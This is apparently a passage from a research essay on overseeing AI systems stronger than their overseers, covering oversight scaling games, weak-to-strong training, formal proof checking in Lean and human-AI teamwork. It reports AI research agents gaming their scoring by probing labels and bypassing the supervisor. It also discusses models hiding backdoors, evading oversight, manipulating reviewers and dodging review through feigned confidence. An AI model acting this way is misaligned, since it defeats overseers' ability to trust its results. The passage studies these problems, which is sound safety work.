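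The simple calculation fails if the experts' fields are not a fair sample of the model's errors. If only cardiologists are available and the model rarely makes mistakes about hearts, it will look more accurate than it is. The method also helps less when a judge has a single case, since ruling out heart disease still leaves four possible diagnoses. The paper reports that the same statements can help train an AI system, where signals that are useful across many cases matter more than a verdict on each one.

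### Oversight across a larger gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch an opponent. They gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent, using the Elo system from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers.

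The estimates assume that developers divide the gap into the best number of steps. In each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success with a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
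| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap widened. Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, better models were better judges, while debaters' results stayed about the same however capable they were, probably because each debater faced an opponent. In the programming game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers. They more often succeeded in making a hidden fault that worked, though their faults were no harder to spot.

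Engels and colleagues extrapolated the 400-point figures from straight lines fitted to results for models that differed by at most 274 points. The models in the study misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned during training to evade oversight might use different methods.

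## What can be overseen without being followed?

The judge of a debate can skip most of an argument but must still follow the step in dispute. Two other kinds of supervision require less understanding. A supervisor can label examples as well as possible and rely on a stronger model to infer what the supervisor meant by the labels. Or the supervisor can ask for a proof in a form that a small program can check, however long or strange the proof is.

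### Training on flawed labels

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested how much a strong model could learn from a weak supervisor. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each pair of models, the experiment went like this:

1. The smaller model, the supervisor, learned a task from correct answers. It then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
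2. The larger model, the student, learned the task from those labels.
3. A second copy of the larger model learned the task from correct answers. Its score served as the ceiling.

The main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 78%, the student recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 0.6 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

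Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Training in stages, through models of intermediate size |
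| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without their ratings, which added 10 to 20 points |

Rewarding confidence made the student more likely to keep its own answer when that answer differed from the label. This reduced performance on some tasks, including ones where larger models do worse even when trained on correct answers.

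The students did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to RLHF. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary RLHF may work poorly on superhuman models.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student can outperform its supervisor only if it already has some grasp of what the labels are about. Burns and colleagues looked for this by training a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. Training the model on flawed labels from a weak supervisor made the correct answer easier to find, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 72% to 78%. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%.

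The student must also avoid learning the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and get 400 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, judging programs by their actual safety matches only 600 of the labels, but no other simple rule does better. If the mistakes are exactly the 400 longest programs, predicting what people would say matches all 1,000. A student that trains for long enough will tend to learn that rule because it fits every label.

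One way to detect copying is to count how often the student agrees with these people. A student that was always right would agree with them on about 60% of the programs, so agreement well above 60% means that it shares some of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues found this pattern in their students, which began to pick up the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the training examples. Larger students copied less than smaller ones.

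That last finding may not carry over to people. The large models had no special practice at imitating small models, whereas a model that has read a lot of human writing is well prepared to predict what a person would say. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic for this reason. They also worried that the students had met similar questions in earlier training, which might not be true of superhuman skills. To test this, they used AlexNet, a much older image classifier, to supervise image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The students still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

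Later theoretical work, mostly on much simpler models, supports both conditions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes an analysis in which the student succeeds because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can take the easy features of a task from its teacher and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses differences in what the two models have learned to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy.

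Other explanations rely on the student having greater capacity, on a penalty for complicated solutions, or on stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a case with none of these, where the number of examples the teacher labels matters.

The supervisor's quality still limits the result. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the supervisor has to do well on new examples and be confident only when it is likely to be right. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) adds that a misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment on to the student.

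### AI agents search for a better method

The largest recent improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The model again had to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

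One of their methods, which recovered 75%, uses the way the strong model already groups the examples to filter out the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor marked a reply as bad but marked the similar replies grouped with it as good, the label is suspect. The method discards the half of the examples whose labels fit worst and trains the student on the rest.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, when applied elsewhere, recovered 94% of the gap in judging mathematical solutions and 47% in judging programs. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse on programs. It relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were much poorer for programs. The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a percentage point, which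 could be noise. Before training, the model showed only a weak preference between the two replies, although the researchers suspect that they asked for it too crudely. In both failures, the method could draw on too little of the strong model's own knowledge.

The agents also cheated. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could learn a correct label by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the supervisor. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught. Anthropic concludes that people will have to inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

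For now, people can understand the agents' ideas in far less time than they would need to invent them, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did, though they expect later ideas to be harder. A deeper problem is that the score depends on correct answers, which the supervisor of a superhuman system would not have. A developer who used the best method on a task that nobody can mark could not tell whether it had recovered 97% of the gap or 23%.

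### How a small program certifies a proof

Formal proof avoids that problem because its guarantee applies to the individual case. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof, someone writes the theorem's statement in code, and a person or an AI system writes code for the proof. Lean expands the proof until each step applies either a basic rule or a theorem it has already checked. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step against the rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

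The false proof that 2 = 1 assumes a = b and then cancels the factor a − b from both sides of an equation. Lean's cancellation theorem requires a proof that the factor is not zero. Since a − b is zero, no such proof exists, and the kernel rejects the step, however plausible the surrounding steps look and whether or not the author wanted to deceive.

A reader therefore has to trust the kernel but not the author. The kernel differs in this way from the learned verifiers in prover-verifier games, which may have blind spots that nobody can list. Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for routine use. The formal proof of Hales's own subject, the Kepler conjecture on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

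Kernels can have bugs, and AI systems are good at finding them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions. An independent checker did examine that part, but a recent version had an unrelated bug, so the false proof got past both. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

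De Moura, who created Lean, describes the response in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. That consistency proof depends on the set theory behind it being consistent and on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. It does not cover bugs in the software that turns the kernel's code into a running program. To guard against those, the developers also translated the kernel into another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur.

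### Someone has to read the statement

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to check, and a one-line proof would pass.

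Reading a theorem's statement can itself be a large job. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made it false.

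On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

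But the code did not always prove the paper's main theorem. Xena points out that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have thought it proved the conjecture.

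Even code that proves the main theorem may not match the written argument, as with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains that an AI system that only has to get Lean to accept some proof of the theorem is free to change the argument until it works. Translating every definition and step faithfully is much harder. The paper proves that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, a problem no program can solve in every case.

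### Proofs about programs

The same method can show that software has a certain property on every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). It had to fix bugs in some of them first. An earlier, human-written proof of the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

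The guarantees are narrow. One library for RISC-V chips has proofs that test programs using it cannot crash with a memory error, provided that they run one task at a time and the input stays below a set size. Even within those limits, the library could return wrong answers.

Another example is zlib, a widely used program for compressing files. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI system rewrote it in Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. The blog kirancodes.me discusses what "correct" covers here and quotes one of the main theorems, which concerns decompressing what the program has compressed. If the only requirement were that decompression returns the original file, a program that left every file unchanged would meet it and save no space. Someone has to notice that this requirement leaves out making files smaller, but that person doesn't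 need to be able to write a compressor or read its code.

### Certainty and understanding

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their subject. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that treating famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. A certificate from Lean, a proof checker, does not answer this objection, because it can show that a proof is correct without anyone understanding it.

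Hales instead values the reliability of mathematics "in support of science and civilization". Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues want both. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), they support a large effort to formalize mathematics but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

People can also be certain that a result is true before they understand it, and that certainty can help them understand it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of setting *n* switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on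 it.

Proofs that relied on the refuted hypothesis lost their support as soon as the refutation was certain, whether or not anyone understood the new algorithm. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. They could look for a better explanation without wondering whether the result was wrong.

The mathematician Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin confirmed the proof with only minor corrections. The team also used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof without fully understanding it.

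### Where a specification can replace following

A *specification* is an exact statement of what the work must achieve. People can rely on one instead of following the work if they can write it down, understand it and have a machine check the work against it.

| Task | What people have to follow | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The statement and its definitions | Why the theorem is true |
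| Preventing memory errors in a library | The definition of an error and the conditions of use | Whether the library does its job |
| Compressing files | The rules for restoring files, and limits on size and speed | Anything the rules omit |
| Calculating pensions | The pension law, rewritten as exact rules | Whether the rules express the law |
| Advising a patient | No complete specification exists | Whether the advice is good |

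Reading only the specification saves the most effort when it is much shorter than the work. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, but its proof took 13 million. For a pension system, a full specification might be nearly as long as the program, and its readers could make the same mistakes as the programmers. If it defined a leap year as any year divisible by four, the kernel would certify a program that pays people on 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist.

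Partial specifications are often more practical. The pension office could ask for a proof that every payment falls on a date that exists. This requirement is short enough for people to check carefully and, with the right calendar rule, would expose the fault. The proof would not show that anyone receives the right amount. A proof about the program would also not show how people will respond to it once in use.

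Many tasks have no useful specification, such as choosing the better of two replies, deciding which research question to pursue or judging whether a patient would accept a side effect. People can often recognise good examples without being able to define what makes them good, so they can train a model by labelling examples. But labels don't guarantee that the model will handle the next case correctly, and they work only if the strong model has learned what the supervisor meant. Even if a hospital trained a system on doctors' labels and proved that it never exceeds the maximum dose, the hospital would still need someone who can tell whether a particular patient should take the drug.

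## Can people contribute to work that an AI does better?

A doctor who reviews an AI system's prescriptions may catch some of its mistakes, but may also overrule it when it is right. If the system is the better prescriber, even a knowledgeable doctor's changes can do more harm than good.

### Teams and their stronger members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, and their participants included doctors, students and online workers.

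They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.5 is a gap of half a standard deviation. On average, the teams beat people working alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone:

| Comparisons | Team against its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
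| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Producing open-ended content | +0.19 |

A person and an AI working together usually did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone. This pattern fits the chess pairs in which a weaker engine stopped helping as its partner improved.

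The gain for open-ended content comes from only 34 comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but it differs significantly from the loss for choices. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks divide more naturally. For example, a person can decide what a picture should show while the AI fills in the details. In the choice tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and in more than 95% of all the systems the person made the final one. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether this helps.

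Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change the team's results. This weighs against the idea that a weaker partner only needs more information.

These averages are for an earlier generation of AI. Current models are far more capable, so the second row of the table now applies to many more tasks. The collection also leaves out work that neither team member could do alone, where a team might help most.

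A trial with a stronger model found a similar loss. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. All could use their usual references, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Most of that advantage disappeared when doctors used the model, though the researchers may have written better instructions for it than the doctors did.

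### When overriding helps

Suppose an AI system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a person answers 70 correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the questions divide like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

The person and the AI disagree on 34 questions. The team gets 90 right if the person always gives way and 70 if the person always insists. If the person insisted only on the seven questions that they had right and the AI had wrong, the score would rise to 97, so even a much weaker partner can contribute.

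Those seven are hard to find because all 34 disagreements look similar to the person, who thinks the system is wrong each time but is mistaken in 27 of them.

Suppose the person can partly tell which disagreements they are right about, and insists in 80% of those where they are right and 40% of those where they are wrong. On average, they correct 5.6 of the AI's wrong answers and overrule 10.8 of its right ones, so the team gets about 85 right. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as in the experiments where the AI outperformed the person.

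To improve on the system, the person must be more than 27/7 times, or nearly four times, as likely to insist when right as when wrong. If the system is right with probability a and the person with probability h, the general condition is:

(chance of insisting when right) / (chance of insisting when wrong) > a(1 − h) / [(1 − a)h]

If the system were right 99% of the time, the same person would need a ratio above 42. A reviewer whose interventions improve the results of this year's model could therefore worsen the results of next year's while being just as careful.

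Shared mistakes raise the threshold too. If the person also misses eight of the ten questions the 90% system gets wrong, they can correct only two of its errors but could spoil 22 of its correct answers. The required ratio rises from about four to 11.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made an AI's results worse on one task and better on another. The interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy were the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%, so people's changes spoiled about four more answers per 100 than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

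Someone who knows a fact the system lacks can meet the condition much more easily. A nurse might know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, although the record still lists it. She may overrule the system only once in 50 cases, but she will nearly always be right when she does. Knowing such a fact lets her contribute without being a better prescriber than the system.

Another approach is to limit the damage a bad override can do. In the wildfire game described earlier, the AI removed poor options before the player chose, and the players did slightly better than the AI alone.

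### Where people still step in

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how their own researchers work with AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, covers tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. It reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

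The post doesn't describe the interventions, so a researcher who supplied a missing password might count the same as one who noticed that an experiment couldn't answer its question. An intervention in a successful task also doesn't show that the agent would have failed without it.

Agents have come to need less help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which covers OpenAI's November update, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. These results can't be combined with the September figure into a single trend, because they are shares of all tasks, while the September figure was a share of successful ones, and OpenAI had also revised its method.

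OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Some of the rise may therefore come from people getting better at choosing suitable tasks, a contribution that a count of interventions would not measure. The choice matters because the rate of success without help ranged from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for watching training runs for problems.

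People's advantage also seems to lie in choosing what to investigate. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and the September post says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

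People at OpenAI already get help with technical problems from AI instead of from each other. Several teams there used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26% figure. The Chinese news outlet IT之家 reports that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

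People who supervise AI agents can still end up seeing little of their work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about 84 minutes for every eight hours of it.

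Some of what people do in these companies depends more on their authority than on their ability. In one case at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. An engineer who knows that another team is about to replace the pipeline might sensibly refuse, but one who always agrees takes responsibility for the decision without improving it. OpenAI likewise says that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

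### Combining different strengths

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that people and AI can supervise AI better together than either could alone, because each is good at different things. They call this *complementarity* and propose two ways to achieve it. In *rater assistance*, an AI system points out flaws to a person or does part of the checking. In *hybridization*, people and AI systems judge separately, and a rule determines whose judgement to use in each case.

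Suppose an AI rater checks 100 answers. It is confident about 80 of them and judges 76 of those correctly. Of the other 20, it judges 12 correctly, and people would judge 15 correctly. Sending those 20 to people raises the number of correct judgments from 88 to 91, even if people would judge only 75 of all 100 correctly.

Hybridization takes the decision about when to intervene away from the person, who may be bad at making it. But the rule in this example depends on the AI rater having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The rule would never send people the four mistakes the rater was confident about, and a system could avoid human review just by expressing confidence.

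In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Bridgers and colleagues tested two ways of combining people and AI to check facts in AI-written text. Dividing cases between them according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. Giving people an AI assistant also made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. An assistant therefore seems safer when it gives people evidence rather than its own conclusions, at least if they can understand that evidence.

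Fact-checking questions have answers that don't depend on the checker, but Bridgers and colleagues described people as "definitionally accurate" about their values. A commenter on their post objected that this assumption fails for hard questions, because people answer differently in different contexts and may reject their earlier answers when they think about how they reached them. The commenter argued that this would be a paradox if people were always accurate about their values.

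Bridgers replied that the term had been misleading. Her claim was that people are the source of information about their values, though they can be wrong about what those values imply, especially when they are rushed or badly informed. If nobody would endorse an action even under the best conditions, it cannot be in line with human values. She suggested that selected people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI system would then draft a constitution for itself from their answers. The people would criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted one another.

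The commenter's second objection is harder to answer. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a capable enough AI could predict its verdict. If the prediction is accurate, the committee never has to meet. A real meeting could even be worse, because the AI could manipulate the people in it.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate. Some people would have to check it, and keep checking as values changed or the system drifted. A system might also predict honestly during tests and behave differently afterwards.

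Her reply shows that people must be involved somewhere, but not that they must judge every case. For frequent decisions, developers could compare the system's predictions with real committees' verdicts on a random sample. If the system couldn't tell which cases were in the sample, it would have difficulty behaving well only when tested. Developers would have no such comparisons for a rare and irreversible decision, so the case for asking people directly is stronger there.

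### Learning from a stronger system

People may be able to contribute more if they learn from the systems that surpass them. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to four top grandmasters.

They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that accompanied a plan, favouring simple ones that involved few parts of the network. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, which they tested by checking whether another AI system could learn and use the idea. They then selected chess positions that illustrated each idea.

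In one of these positions, AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, but by AlphaZero's calculations, only regrouping keeps its advantage. The grandmasters learned from examples like this one without needing the ideas put into words.

After seeing AlphaZero's choices, all four grandmasters got better at finding its moves. Their comments also suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. The new ideas often combined familiar ones in ways that broke the usual principles of human chess.

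Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is. Comparing scores before and after also can't distinguish learning an idea from getting used to the puzzles. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because the ideas might lie just beyond what such players could discover alone. A club player might see a queen move backwards without understanding why.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Players' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

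This evidence covers a whole profession over several years, but it is observational, so other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed. Players may also have memorised some of the moves the programs play most often, which would help them less in unfamiliar positions.

Go players are unusually well placed to learn from AI because a program can evaluate any move immediately and the rules stay the same throughout their careers. An engineer who studies an AI system's bridge design may wait decades to find out whether it was good. Even the best students may not catch up, since Go programs remain far stronger than the professionals who learn from them. But a partner who learns to understand a system's plans can follow more of its work without becoming its equal.

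### Over-reliance and lost skill

Working with a stronger system can also make people less able to do the work themselves. *Over-reliance* means accepting the system's answer when one's own judgement or a quick check would have shown it to be wrong. The person may still have the skill but not use it. If this continues long enough, the skill may fade, and the person will then do worse even without the system.

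In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured such a decline. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations, and doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

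Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in both periods were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every 100.

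The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop. It also cannot show whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise growths or had become less attentive without the highlighting. Either would matter to a patient examined on a day when the system was unavailable.

Such a decline makes a person less able both to substitute for the system and to check it. In the earlier example, a person who was right 70% of the time had to be nearly four times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. If that person's accuracy falls to 60% while the system's stays at 90%, they must be six times as likely.

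Doctors might keep the skill by regularly practising without the AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. A hospital could, for example, have its doctors do one examination in ten unaided. But if the AI helps them find more growths, some patients would get a worse examination so that their doctors could still work without it.

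## Are there actions a weaker partner cannot be brought to follow?

Practice can keep a partner's skills from fading, and studying a stronger system can extend them. But some good actions might be impossible for any weaker partner to follow, however well trained. For example, they might have no short justification, or have their effects through parts of the world that the partner doesn't understand.

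### Moves without a short explanation

Chess players often copy an engine's recommended move and then don't know how to continue. Hamade and colleagues suggest in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that some of these moves may have no brief explanation. To prove that a move wins, a player needs an answer to every possible reply at each turn. If a move forces checkmate on the player's fifth turn and the opponent always has 30 legal replies, writing out the whole win takes 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play.

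A rule can sometimes replace all those lines. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player should take one. The opponent can then play in 243 ways (three choices in each of five rounds), but the first player can beat them all by following one rule: always leave a multiple of four. With 401 stones, the opponent has more than 10⁴⁷ ways to play, and the first player still wins by following the same rule.

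Hamade and colleagues doubt that every game has such shortcuts, because computer scientists believe that evaluating game trees in general is not in NP. If that belief is correct, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can cover every winning position in every game.

This claim is about the hardest positions as games grow without limit. It doesn't establish how common such positions are, or whether any particular move on an ordinary chessboard has no short proof. Most of the 810,000 lines above might end quickly because the opponent loses a queen. The engine also has limited time, so a position too hard to have a short proof may be too hard for the engine too. The claim matters most when an engine has learned good judgement from millions of games but cannot explain it. Even then, two debaters could in theory settle some questions that have no short proof, although obfuscated arguments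 make this harder in practice.

A partner may not need a proof. Hamade and colleagues call an action interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. Some moves meet this standard without any explanation, but a good explanation isn't always enough to make a move meet it. A player might understand ten pages of analysis of a sacrifice and still go wrong two moves later.

### Steps the weaker model would not have taken

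A language model's gains from RLVR may also depend on steps that a weaker model would rarely take. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RLVR. The original and trained models gave almost the same next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL, a training recipe that kept the model close to its original behaviour, and at more than 83% under DAPO, which let it change more.

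To test whether the remaining positions mattered, the researchers let one model write an answer but had the other choose the next token wherever their predictions differed substantially. The results below are for the 2024 AIME competition.

| Main writer | Model that steps in | Tokens changed per answer | Main writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
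| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on a small share of choices that the original model would usually have made differently. This supports the idea of a limit, since a senior that gave up those choices to stay predictable would lose its gains from training. It may also be why Jiao and colleagues' senior lost more than five points under the strong penalty for drifting.

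But the same table shows a weaker model continuing successfully from steps it would seldom have taken. The original model wrote more than nine tenths of each answer and still matched the trained one. On the 2025 competition, changing 13 tokens per answer raised the original model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. Where the models differed substantially, the DAPO model's first choice was still among the original's top three more than 80% of the time, so the steps were fairly close to the original's own choices.

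The trained model kept stepping in at the critical moments, so the original model had help that a partner taking over would lack. When Meng and colleagues capped the number of changes the trained model could make and left the original to finish alone, accuracy rose gradually with the cap, and even the first few changes helped. A partner might therefore keep some of the gain after the stronger model stops helping, and Jiao and colleagues' tandem-trained pair kept nearly all of it. In both studies, though, the weaker model was an earlier version of the stronger one.

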